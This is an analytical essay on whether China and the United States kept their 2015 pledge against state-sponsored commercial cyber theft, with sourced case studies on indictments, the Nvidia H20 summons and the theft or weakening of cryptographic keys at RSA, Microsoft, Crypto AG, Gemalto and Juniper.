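The two governments had a forum for discussing the problem as it developed. At the first ministerial dialogue, on 1 December 2015, they reviewed cases from their September talks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They also agreed on guidelines for requesting help, which met a practical need. Lewis reported that China's Ministry of Public Security had responded to two of the eleven requests for help the FBI sent it in 2013. The official summaries give no comparable figure for later years, so it is hard to tell whether the guidelines helped.

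At the second round, in Beijing in June 2016, the two sides promised to prioritize cooperation against the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain (U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016)). At the third round, in December, they again committed to refrain from such theft and planned a fourth round for 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records a recommendation to meet once a year, although Obama and Xi had agreed to meet twice a year.

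The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met on 4 October 2017 and also dealt with deportations, drugs and fugitives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) says that the documents from the three earlier rounds remained valid and that both sides hoped to make enough progress for another meeting in 2018.

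There is no public record of that second meeting. By October 2018 relations were so poor that The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) described such a meeting as hard to imagine. China had just withdrawn from a separate dialogue on diplomacy and security, amid disputes over Taiwan and over American sanctions on China for buying Russian weapons. The cyber talks thus lapsed along with several others, for reasons that had little to do with hacking. They lapsed too late to have caused the return of commercial theft, but without them the two governments had one less way to deal with it.

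The hotline took almost a year to set up. In December 2015 the two sides agreed to work out its purpose and procedures. By June 2016 they had a plan and intended to test it before September, but the main result so far was a pair of temporary email addresses, according to Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*. China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August that the hotline was running, according to Segal. That December, both governments welcomed its launch and agreed to "continue to use" it.

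The best evidence of use concerns the email channel. Chinese participants at the January 2017 meeting in Beijing said that it had handled more than 2,000 incidents, mainly fake websites, website flaws and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). If that is right and the channel opened in June 2016, it handled nearly 300 incidents a month, which suggests routine technical reports. But no published source describes a particular call on the hotline or shows either government using it to raise a case of state-sponsored commercial theft.

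### Iklé's question: after detection, what?

The American strategist Fred Iklé had described the underlying problem in January 1961, in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". The United States was then discussing a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union, and much of the debate was about detecting secret tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his objection that "detecting violations is not enough". A government will still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, avoid or absorb the response. In the formula, multiplying a high chance of being caught by a very small penalty still gives a result near zero.

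In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) examined what a violator might fear. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might respond politically or take military measures, either to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement or to go further. Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. He also thought the injured country might let a violation pass to protect long-term policies it cared about more.

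Restoring the old position did little to deter violations either. A violator gains if it escapes notice and only returns to where it started if it is caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought a punishment had to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Imposing it would also harm the injured country, which had to show beforehand that it was willing to accept that harm.

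The 2015 agreement was in one respect even harder to enforce than a nuclear test ban. If the Soviet Union had secretly tested a bomb, the United States could have resumed its own tests. But Washington had always said that it did not steal secrets for American companies, so it had no such practice to resume, and returning a stolen design would not undo the theft. The United States could still punish violations, but cutting off business with a large Chinese company would have hurt that company's American customers and suppliers, and the administration had other business with Beijing.

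Lewis cited Iklé's article approvingly in 2015 and predicted that the limits of the agreement would depend on how Washington responded to the first violations. But he also thought that espionage could not be deterred, since even the threat of nuclear war had not stopped Soviet spying. Both views can be true if a state will not give up spying altogether but might give up one kind of theft that matters less to it. A moderate penalty could be enough to stop that kind of theft, provided the state expects the penalty to be imposed.

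### Do indictments deter?

Indictments identify and blame hackers but do much less to punish them. After the APT10 charges in December 2018, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argued in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that the American approach was not working. Williams repeated the argument in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, written after prosecutors charged Chinese hackers with the 2017 theft of Americans' personal data from the credit agency Equifax. Those defendants were in China and would almost certainly never stand trial. He wrote that if the aim was deterrence, the strategy had "all the earmarks of a spectacular failure", because state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished.

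This criticism has some force, because if charges alone deterred theft, one would expect it to fall as charges multiplied. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), an article on criminal charges as a policy tool, counted twenty-three further sets of charges against foreign hackers and people behind online influence operations from five countries, including China. In 2018 alone, US prosecutors brought China-related hacking cases against at least a dozen individuals and companies, yet officials said the theft continued (WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?*).

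The success of the 2014 indictment of five PLA officers is not strong evidence that the later charges would work too. Lewis said that the indictment had "a powerful effect", since Chinese officials hated it and did not want sanctions as well, and FireEye's count of intrusions began to fall at about that time. But in a Lawfare post the day after the indictment, the author saw the charges as a sign that Washington might retaliate further, and thought they could work only if it kept up its resolve. The sanctions order and the threats before Xi's visit met that condition in 2015. The later charges had no comparable threat behind them. The 2014 indictment is also a single case, and Xi was disciplining the army at the same time.

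The other defence of criminal charges is that deterrence is the wrong test. Charges can establish what the United States considers unacceptable, as Axios' *The risks and rewards of charging state-backed hackers* (2021) put it, even if they do not stop the behaviour. They are also more specific than a general accusation, because prosecutors have to name people, victims and dates. Sometimes the accused is also taken into custody. American authorities obtained custody of one MSS officer, Xu Yanjun, whose arrest Kozy lists among the important events in the history of Chinese cyber espionage.

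This defence is stronger when the charges match the norm. The Equifax case was mainly about personal data, and so was a May 2019 case, described in Lawfare, over the theft of records on nearly 80 million customers of the health insurer Anthem. American officials had regarded the similar OPM breach as ordinary spying, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from these cases that Washington objected to being hacked in general, not just to the theft of trade secrets.

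Charges can also harm the country that brings them. Axios warned that other governments might retaliate against American intelligence officials. In November 2017, Segal found the Chinese side still angry about the 2014 indictment, and thought this was why it would not agree to talks between the PLA and the US military about cyber operations.

The Commission's 2022 proposals are closer to what Iklé had in mind. The Commission recommended sanctions on the hackers' employers and a list of Chinese companies that had benefited from technology that was stolen or obtained by coercion. For a rolling five-year period, the Treasury could ban investment in the listed companies and the Commerce Department could refuse them export licences. These measures would penalise the companies that gained from the theft, unlike a criminal charge against a hacker who never leaves China.

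## Did the United States keep its side, and how does Beijing read the record?

The pledge against theft bound both governments, so an accusation that Washington broke it has to meet the same four conditions as one against Beijing: business data was stolen, the state was involved, the purpose was commercial, and the theft took place after the pledge.

### The American rule on trade secrets

The 2015 pledge in effect asked China to accept a limit that American intelligence agencies already had. In January 2014 Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which let those agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and not to give American companies and business sectors a competitive advantage. The wording of the pledge is close to that of the directive.

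Under a footnote in PPD-28, certain economic purposes, such as detecting violations of trade rules or sanctions, do not count as seeking a competitive advantage. The pledge has no such footnote. The directive also applied to signals intelligence, mainly intercepted communications, and not to the work of human agents.

President Joe Biden revoked most of PPD-28 in October 2022 (White House, *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28*, 2022). But an executive order he signed the same day kept the rule on trade secrets in almost the same words (Federal Register, 2022).

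American officials had debated for decades whether to share intelligence with American companies. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), by the former CIA deputy director David Cohen, describes a proposal in the early 1970s to give intelligence to Detroit's carmakers, which were struggling against Japanese competition. President Richard Nixon's intelligence advisers rejected it as "inappropriate". A later CIA director, Stansfield Turner, found little support for the idea inside the agency. He raised it again in the 1990s, according to Lawfare. One officer told the director at the time, "I'm prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company."

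Cohen also gives a more self-interested reason for the rule. The United States led in many technologies, so it had more to lose than to gain if commercial spying became acceptable. This supports a common Chinese suspicion that Washington condemns the kind of espionage it needs least. But the fact that the rule served American interests does not mean the United States broke it.

### Huawei and Petrobras

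The best-known evidence against the United States comes from the documents Snowden leaked. In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted the network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. The company's name appeared in training slides, which did not show what the agency had taken. Brazil was about to auction rights to a large offshore oil field, and President Dilma Rousseff said that if the report was true, the motive was economic.

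Clapper replied that the United States does collect economic and financial intelligence, partly to get early warning of financial crises. He denied that it steals trade secrets for American companies or gives them what it collects. On this view, the United States may legitimately spy on an oil company to help officials understand energy markets, but not pass the company's survey data to an American bidder.

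In March 2014 the *New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had entered the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the PLA, and it hoped to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. According to *Der Spiegel*, the NSA obtained the source code of some Huawei products. That code would have been valuable to an American competitor such as Cisco, but the reports did not show that the NSA gave it to one.

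Both operations came before September 2015, so neither could have broken the pledge. A repeat of the Huawei operation today would meet three of the conditions, but its known purposes would make it security espionage. Petrobras is harder to classify because the slides reveal little about what the NSA wanted.

The American distinction also depends on what happens to the information after the theft, which outsiders cannot see. The victim knows that a foreign agency has its files and must trust it not to share them. Economic intelligence can help companies even if they never see it. For example, a trade negotiator who has read the other side's instructions may win better terms for American exporters. The pledge does not clearly cover this kind of help, but a foreign company that loses business because of it may not see much difference.

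### China's accusations since 2024

China has since accused the United States of what the pledge forbids. On 18 December 2024 its national computer emergency team, CNCERT, announced that it had handled two attacks aimed at stealing trade secrets. CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks* reports that CNCERT blamed a "suspected" US intelligence agency without naming it. The victims were an advanced materials design and research institute and a large energy and digital information company, which the hackers had allegedly been attacking since May 2023.

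A month later CNCERT published a report on each case. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) reports that one of the attacks began on 19 August 2024, when the intruders used a flaw in a document management system to steal an administrator's password. Two days later they logged in with it. According to CNCERT's December notice, the intruders at the materials institute then used its software update service to put malware on more than 270 computers.

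These details make it plausible that somebody broke in and took valuable files. They are much weaker evidence of who did it, and CNCERT did not name an American company that received the files. Advanced materials also have military uses, so even if a US agency was responsible, it may have wanted the research for security reasons.

CNCERT later made a similar accusation about the hacking of a Chinese encryption company. The evidence, as summarised in Nasni Consultants' *China Accuses US of Hacking Major Encryption Firm*, was that the malware resembled tools that analysts had linked to US intelligence and that the intruders mostly worked during American business hours. This is weak evidence on its own. Those are also business hours in Canada and much of Latin America, and other hackers have been able to copy NSA tools since a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked some of them in 2016 and 2017.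 Mandiant's case against Unit 61398 was circumstantial too, but it drew on years of observation. An encryption company is an obvious target for an intelligence service that wants to read its customers' messages.

Washington has barely responded to these claims. SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms* noted that the State Department had not acknowledged the December accusations. This silence leaves the Chinese claims without a detailed rebuttal, but it is not evidence of guilt, since governments rarely discuss their intelligence operations.

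Other Chinese accusations fall outside the theft pledge. In April 2025 China named three alleged NSA agents over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games in Harbin. The Reuters report *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Lee et al., 2025) notes that Chinese bodies had begun making such accusations against the United States and its allies in the previous two years. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian raised the case again in August 2026, calling the attack preparation for sabotage and saying Washington had never responded. If true, the attack on the center would resemble what US agencies say about Volt Typhoon and raise the same question about attacks on critical infrastructure.

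### The CIA's wider targets

In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference in Washington that competition with China required new intelligence targets, because much of the relevant information was in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. According to *Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο* (Νιάκα, 2026), a Greek account of the speech, Ellis regarded Chinese companies as legitimate targets, especially in strategic industries. American officials argue that China separates state and company much less clearly than the United States does.

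Spying on a company does not by itself break the pledge. If the CIA hacked a Chinese chipmaker to learn how soon China could build advanced chips for its military, that would be security espionage, but giving the chipmaker's manufacturing process to Intel would be a breach. If the CIA instead told the Commerce Department which imported machine the chipmaker could not do without, and the department then banned the machine's export to China, American chipmakers would benefit from a weaker competitor. Washington would call this national security, while Beijing could say the aim was to help an American commercial sector. This repeats the dispute over dual-use technology, with the two governments' arguments reversed.

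Ellis had already made the official position harder to defend. Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) reported that the CIA's top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage". The CIA could do this lawfully by warning companies about foreign spies. But the line between state and company in the United States has also become less clear, because the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025.

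Cohen goes further, proposing that agencies collect commercial secrets and deliver them to American firms working on frontier technologies, and that the government formally lift its ban. In late October, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reported in *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* that Donald Trump had not revoked the ban. It also quoted Peter Chase, a former US diplomat, who warned that choosing which companies got the secrets would invite corruption. If the agencies obtained the secrets by hacking, the policy would break the 2015 promise.

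Yet the article is also evidence that the United States has kept its side of the agreement. Cohen was deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, so he was well placed to know what the agency did, and he complains that abstaining from economic espionage has put the country at a disadvantage. He would have little reason to oppose the ban if the agencies were already ignoring it.

The United States has probably kept the theft pledge, since no published case against it meets all four conditions. This is less certain than China's breach, because American prosecutors have published detailed charges against Chinese hackers, while China has released much less about the Americans it accuses. A skilled agency might also have stolen secrets without anyone noticing. The CIA's new targets make a future breach more likely, or at least harder to distinguish from permitted spying.

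### China's account of the agreement

Beijing says it has never done what the agreement prohibits. After the APT10 charges in December 2018, the Foreign Ministry said that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets in any form. Lin took the same position in August 2026, after the United States seized internet domains that it linked to Chinese state hackers. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes him as saying that China "firmly opposes and combats hacking activities in accordance with the law."

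On this account, China complied with the agreement simply by carrying on as before and cooperating against criminals. Beijing's best evidence of compliance is the fall in intrusions between 2014 and 2016, which suggests that Xi was able to restrain Chinese hackers and may have wanted to keep his word. But Chinese officials cannot take credit for that fall without admitting that the state was responsible for at least some of the earlier hacking.

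Wang's stricter standard, proof that the thief profited, is a more careful basis for the denial. CNCERT's public case against the United States does not meet it, because it does not show that any American company gained.

Chinese officials once avoided the American distinction between commercial and security espionage, but they now use it against Washington. Three days after Ellis spoke, China's Ministry of Commerce cited PPD-28 and the 2022 executive order, and accused the United States of ignoring limits it had set for itself. The ministry did not mention the 2015 agreement. In Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson objects that Washington has begun to "blur the boundaries between competition and security". Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) adds that, by Ellis's logic, any industry where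 China becomes competitive could count as a threat.

This objection has some force. If American officials can treat AI, chips and biotechnology as national security matters, it is harder for them to insist that Chinese theft in the same industries must be commercial. They can still argue that the recipient matters, because giving a stolen design to a manufacturer differs from using it to brief a president, but they would need evidence of where the design went.

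China also has a wider complaint about American promises. In a 2019 white paper on the trade talks, the Chinese government accused Washington of going back on its word three times and called the allegations of intellectual property theft groundless. In the economic commitments of September 2015, both countries had promised to limit national security reviews of foreign investment to real security concerns. In Beijing's view, the 2018 tariffs and the later controls on chips broke Xi's wider bargain with Obama, under which China would get stable access to American markets and technology.

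This complaint does not excuse a breach, because neither government made the theft pledge conditional on trade policy. Beijing also cannot easily blame tariffs for any theft, because it denies stealing.

### The H20 summons and location checks

The same distrust extends to American chips. The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export controls. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales to resume after a pause. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the chip.

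TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator's reasons for summoning Nvidia. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and the regulator claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The regulator did not publish a technical analysis showing either feature in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

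Nvidia denied the accusation. A spokesperson's statement, quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, said its chips have no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". This is probably true of the H20, since nobody has publicly demonstrated such a feature. But Nvidia had a great deal of money at stake in China, and a buyer cannot easily confirm that a complex chip contains no hidden functions. Beijing also had a motive to raise doubts, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Still, American agencies have interfered with encryption products in the past, which makes the worry easier to understand.

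The tracking proposal that the regulator mentioned, the Chip Security Act, has since moved closer to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

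*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. An audit would require no tracking function in the chip, so Beijing's objection depends partly on which method the department chooses.

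Technical objections to tracking have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster's account shows at most that Nvidia could add such a feature to future chips, not that the H20 had one in 2025.

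In July 2026 congressional leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. One of the three would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

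The Chip Security Act's definition of a security mechanism does not require a remote off-switch, but the Chinese regulator raised tracking and shutdown together. A buyer would understandably link the two, because the company that signs the chip's firmware could add a shutdown function in a later update.

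## Have the two states respected each other's cryptographic keys?

Intelligence agencies have often sought the secrets on which security systems depend, which is more direct evidence of how a government would treat a key than the theft of a turbine design. Hackers linked to China took such secrets from two American companies, RSA and Microsoft. The CIA secretly owned a firm that sold weakened encryption machines to foreign governments, and British and American spies collected the keys inside mobile phone SIM cards. Nothing on the public record suggests that either government considered keys off limits, although the best-documented American operations mainly targeted countries other than China.

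### The RSA seeds

RSA, an American security company, sold small fobs called SecurID tokens that display a six-digit code, which typically changes every minute. To log in, an employee types her password and the code, which proves that she has the token. Each token computes its codes from a secret number called a seed, and the customer's server uses the same seed to check them. Anyone who has the seed can produce the codes without the token. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, which draws on interviews with executives whose ten-year nondisclosure agreements had expired, reports that RSA kept copies of the seeds on one server in case a customer lost its own.

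Hackers copied RSA's collection of seeds in March 2011. They had been inside the company's network for about five days when an administrator noticed an odd login on 8 March, and staff were soon following them almost in real time. An analyst found the stolen file on a rented server and tried to delete it, but the hackers had moved it seconds earlier.

RSA announced the breach on 17 March, nine days after the odd login, but it was slower to admit how serious the theft was. In its first letter to customers, it said it was confident that the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on them. Darknet (2011) reported that in June RSA acknowledged that the tokens needed replacing, and that its chairman said fuller disclosure would have shown the hackers how to mount further attacks. This excuse is weak, because hackers who had gone to such trouble to steal the seeds presumably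 knew what they were for.

Intruders then used counterfeit credentials to attack at least one American defence contractor. Alexander (2012), the head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* that his command had overseen the replacement of every RSA token in the Defense Department. He said he had seen no related intrusions into the department's own networks.

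Public attribution of the theft to China took a year. SiliconANGLE's *RSA Blames “Nation State” and Tag-Team Hackers for Ides of March* (2011) reported that in October 2011 RSA blamed two hacking groups connected to a state it did not name. Breaking Defense (2012) reported that Alexander named China in March 2012, when a senator asked him for an unclassified example of a Chinese attack. WIRED attributes the theft to the PLA, while security companies have linked it to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558. Both could be right, since RSA believed that two groups were in its network at once, but the published evidence does not show which Chinese organisation ended up with the seeds.

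### Storm-0558 and the Microsoft key

Storm-0558 also carried out the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government body of officials and industry experts. Its deputy chair was Dmitri Alperovitch, the CrowdStrike co-founder who had welcomed the 2015 pledge.

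When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a short piece of data that proves the login succeeded. Microsoft signs these tokens with a signing key, much as a chipmaker signs firmware. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too.

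The hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the American ambassador in Beijing and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board concluded that the group was affiliated with China and was pursuing espionage. This was security espionage, so the 2015 pledge did not forbid it.

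The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the earliest access that investigators could date. Its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which watched for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the hackers first got in.

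Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, but the hackers kept trying to use it. Their attempts helped investigators because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so any new signature had to be a forgery.

Nobody outside the group is known to have learned how it got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

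The hackers could have stolen the key at any time from 2016 onwards, so they may have held it for up to about seven years. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that the theft was connected to an intrusion between April and August 2021, when Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through an engineer's account. If the group took the key then, it held the key for roughly two years before the first known use. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. If it had done so, a key stolen during that intrusion would no longer have worked.

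The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and it recommended reforms at the company. By the time the Board reported, the US government had not announced any sanctions or criminal charges against China over the theft.

Storm-0558 had probably been interested in keys for a long time. Google's threat analysts connected at least one entity tied to the group with Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. The Aurora hackers had tried to find out where companies kept the keys for their login systems and which engineers worked on them. If the links to Aurora and RSA are right, the 2023 theft was part of an effort that had lasted well over a decade and continued while Chinese commercial hacking declined.

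### Crypto AG

The United States and Germany ran the longest known compromise through Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries for their diplomats, soldiers and spies. Miller (2020) revealed in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a *Washington Post* article, that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, controlled the company from 1970. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018.

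The NSA weakened Crypto AG's machines, so the agencies did not need to steal the keys, which customers kept themselves. The NSA could design a circuit whose output looked like an endless stream of random characters but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. This sometimes reduced months of codebreaking to seconds. Crypto AG made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else, and at times in the 1980s its machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

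China never bought the machines. Beijing and Moscow suspected that the company had ties to the West, and Miller considers their suspicions well founded. In this case, the agencies learned about China by reading what other governments wrote about their dealings with it, not by the United States breaking Chinese codes. The case still gives Chinese officials a concrete precedent for the distrust they showed over the H20.

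The attribution is unusually well supported. Miller's account is based on internal CIA and BND histories whose authenticity American and German officials did not dispute. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) also described the company as jointly owned by American and German intelligence. Signs of the arrangement had appeared long before. Documents released in the 1970s revealed incriminating letters between the company's founder and an American codebreaker, and in 1992 Iran arrested a salesman who did not know that his machines were rigged. Swiss intelligence learned about the weak devices from 1993 onwards. SecurityWeek reported that Swiss intelligence then benefited from an exchange of information, and that the Swiss government was not told until late 2019.

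The penalties fell on the wrong people, and neither intelligence agency is known to have faced any. Switzerland suspended export licences for encryption devices in December 2019. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3515/2020, B-4393/2020* (2020) shows that one of the companies affected was Crypto International, which had bought the Crypto AG brand in 2018. Its chairman said he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement. Swiss prosecutors later dropped their criminal case after concluding that Crypto AG had broken no law when it applied for the licences, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm*.

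### Gemalto's SIM cards

A SIM card holds a secret key that encrypts the phone's connection to the network, and the phone company keeps a copy. Gemalto, a Dutch company, made about two billion of these cards a year for some 450 phone companies. In February 2015 The Intercept (2015) reported, from documents Snowden had leaked, that Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ had broken into Gemalto's network in 2010 with the NSA's help. The agencies aimed to collect keys in bulk as manufacturers sent them to phone companies. With the keys, they could decrypt calls they had picked up over the air, including old recordings, without the phone company seeing any trace.

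Gemalto published its own findings six days later. The company accepted that an American and British operation "probably happened". It said it had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in the summer of 2010 but could not identify the attackers at the time. But Gemalto insisted that the spies had reached only its office network, where it stored no SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said it had never supplied the Somali operator from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys.

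Gemalto had an interest in reassuring its customers, and it spent only six days investigating events five years old. GCHQ also claimed in a slide that it believed it had the company's "entire network". But the leaked documents support part of Gemalto's defence. They record only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges, about 2 per cent, as coming from SIM suppliers, and GCHQ's automated collection failed against Pakistani operators, whose keys Gemalto sent through a secure transfer system. The agencies very probably stole large numbers of SIM keys, but it is uncertain how many they took from Gemalto.

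Some of the targets were Chinese. In a three-month trial, GCHQ collected more email addresses from Huawei employees than from any other group, and in 2011 it listed more than a dozen Gemalto sites it was targeting, including one in China. This doesn't show that the agencies obtained keys for Chinese phone networks. Huawei sold equipment worldwide, so its engineers' emails could have helped GCHQ reach operators in other countries.

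A Dutch member of parliament demanded an explanation from his government, but no published account describes a penalty for either agency.

### The Juniper firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American company, makes firewalls that also encrypt traffic between offices. Encryption needs random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. From 2008, Juniper's NetScreen firewalls included a random number generator that the NSA had written. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* reports that Juniper included it because the Pentagon, a large customer, insisted, although some experts already suspected a back door. Bloomberg's sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed.

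The suspicion concerned a fixed value inside the generator, because whoever chose it could keep a related secret that made the output predictable. In 2012 somebody altered Juniper's code to exploit this weakness. The cryptographer Matthew Green called them only "some unknown party" (Cryptography Engineering, 2015). According to a research paper whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Details about Juniper's Firewall Backdoor*, the unauthorised code allowed outsiders to take control of a firewall remotely and decrypt traffic passing through it.

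Juniper disclosed the code in December 2015, more than three years after the first change. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had made the 2012 change and returned in 2014 to make another. Bloomberg cited two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that supported their account. The evidence is respectable, but no government has publicly confirmed the report.

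The NSA's role is uncertain too. SecurityWeek treats the agency's back door as fact, while Bloomberg attributes the idea to security researchers and notes that the NSA declined to comment. To prevent abuse, Juniper had also changed how it used the algorithm, so even if the NSA planted the weakness, it may never have been able to exploit it in these firewalls.

If both reports are right, an American agency promoted a weak design and a Chinese group used it against the customers of an American company. The group could do this without knowing the agency's secret, by changing the value and keeping a secret of its own. US lawmakers later questioned the NSA about its part, and nobody is known to have punished the hackers.

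### Detection times and penalties

| Case | Who held the secret | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | RSA and its customers | Days before detection | An administrator noticed an odd login | None on China |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | About a month from first dated use to detection; date of theft unknown | A State Department alert | None on China |
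| Crypto AG | Customers, using rigged machines | 48 years | Journalists obtained a CIA history | Swiss export licences suspended |
| Gemalto | SIM makers and phone operators | About five years before exposure | Snowden's documents | None |
| Juniper | The intruders, after 2012 | More than three years | Juniper found the code | None |

Much of the difference in detection time comes from what the secret was for. A spy who uses a stolen key to decrypt intercepted messages does so on his own computers, so the victim has nothing to notice. This describes Crypto AG, Gemalto and part of the Juniper case, which all lasted for years. But the hackers who used the Microsoft key had to present each forged token to Microsoft's servers, which could record its use. A key for signing firmware or licences is similar in this respect, since a signature has no effect until a device receives it.

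But a record is useful only if somebody examines it. The forged tokens passed every check that Microsoft's software made, and the State Department noticed them because it had paid for a particular log and written its own alert. If it had bought the cheaper licence, the hackers might have read the ambassador's email for much longer.

No state is known to have been penalized for taking or weakening the secrets in any of the five cases. The victims bore the consequences, as when RSA had to replace tokens and Microsoft received a humiliating official report. Governments may have retaliated in secret. The United States did indict PLA officers in 2014, but RSA was not among the victims in that case. American officials also had good reason to treat key theft as ordinary spying, as they had treated the OPM breach, because their own agencies were collecting keys too.

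### Thefts that never surface

These five are among the best-documented cases, and they are not a random sample. A successful theft of a key may never become public, so detection looks faster than it is. If a state stole ten keys, and the victims discovered three of the thefts within a month and never discovered the other seven, all the published cases would be ones where the victim found out within a month.

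The documents on Gemalto mention a plan for similar operations against its German competitor Giesecke and Devrient. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the odds that the agencies had attacked only one firm "extraordinarily low" (Schneier, in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*). Recent years are the hardest to judge, because a theft in 2023 would become public only in 2028 if it took as long to surface as the one at Gemalto.

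The two countries' secrets also come out in different ways. Victims discovered the thefts from RSA and Microsoft, so those operations went wrong for the hackers. The Crypto AG and Gemalto operations had gone well for years and became public because journalists obtained secret documents. Chinese intelligence has had no leak on the scale of Snowden's. These cases therefore don't show that American agencies are better at stealing keys or do it more often.

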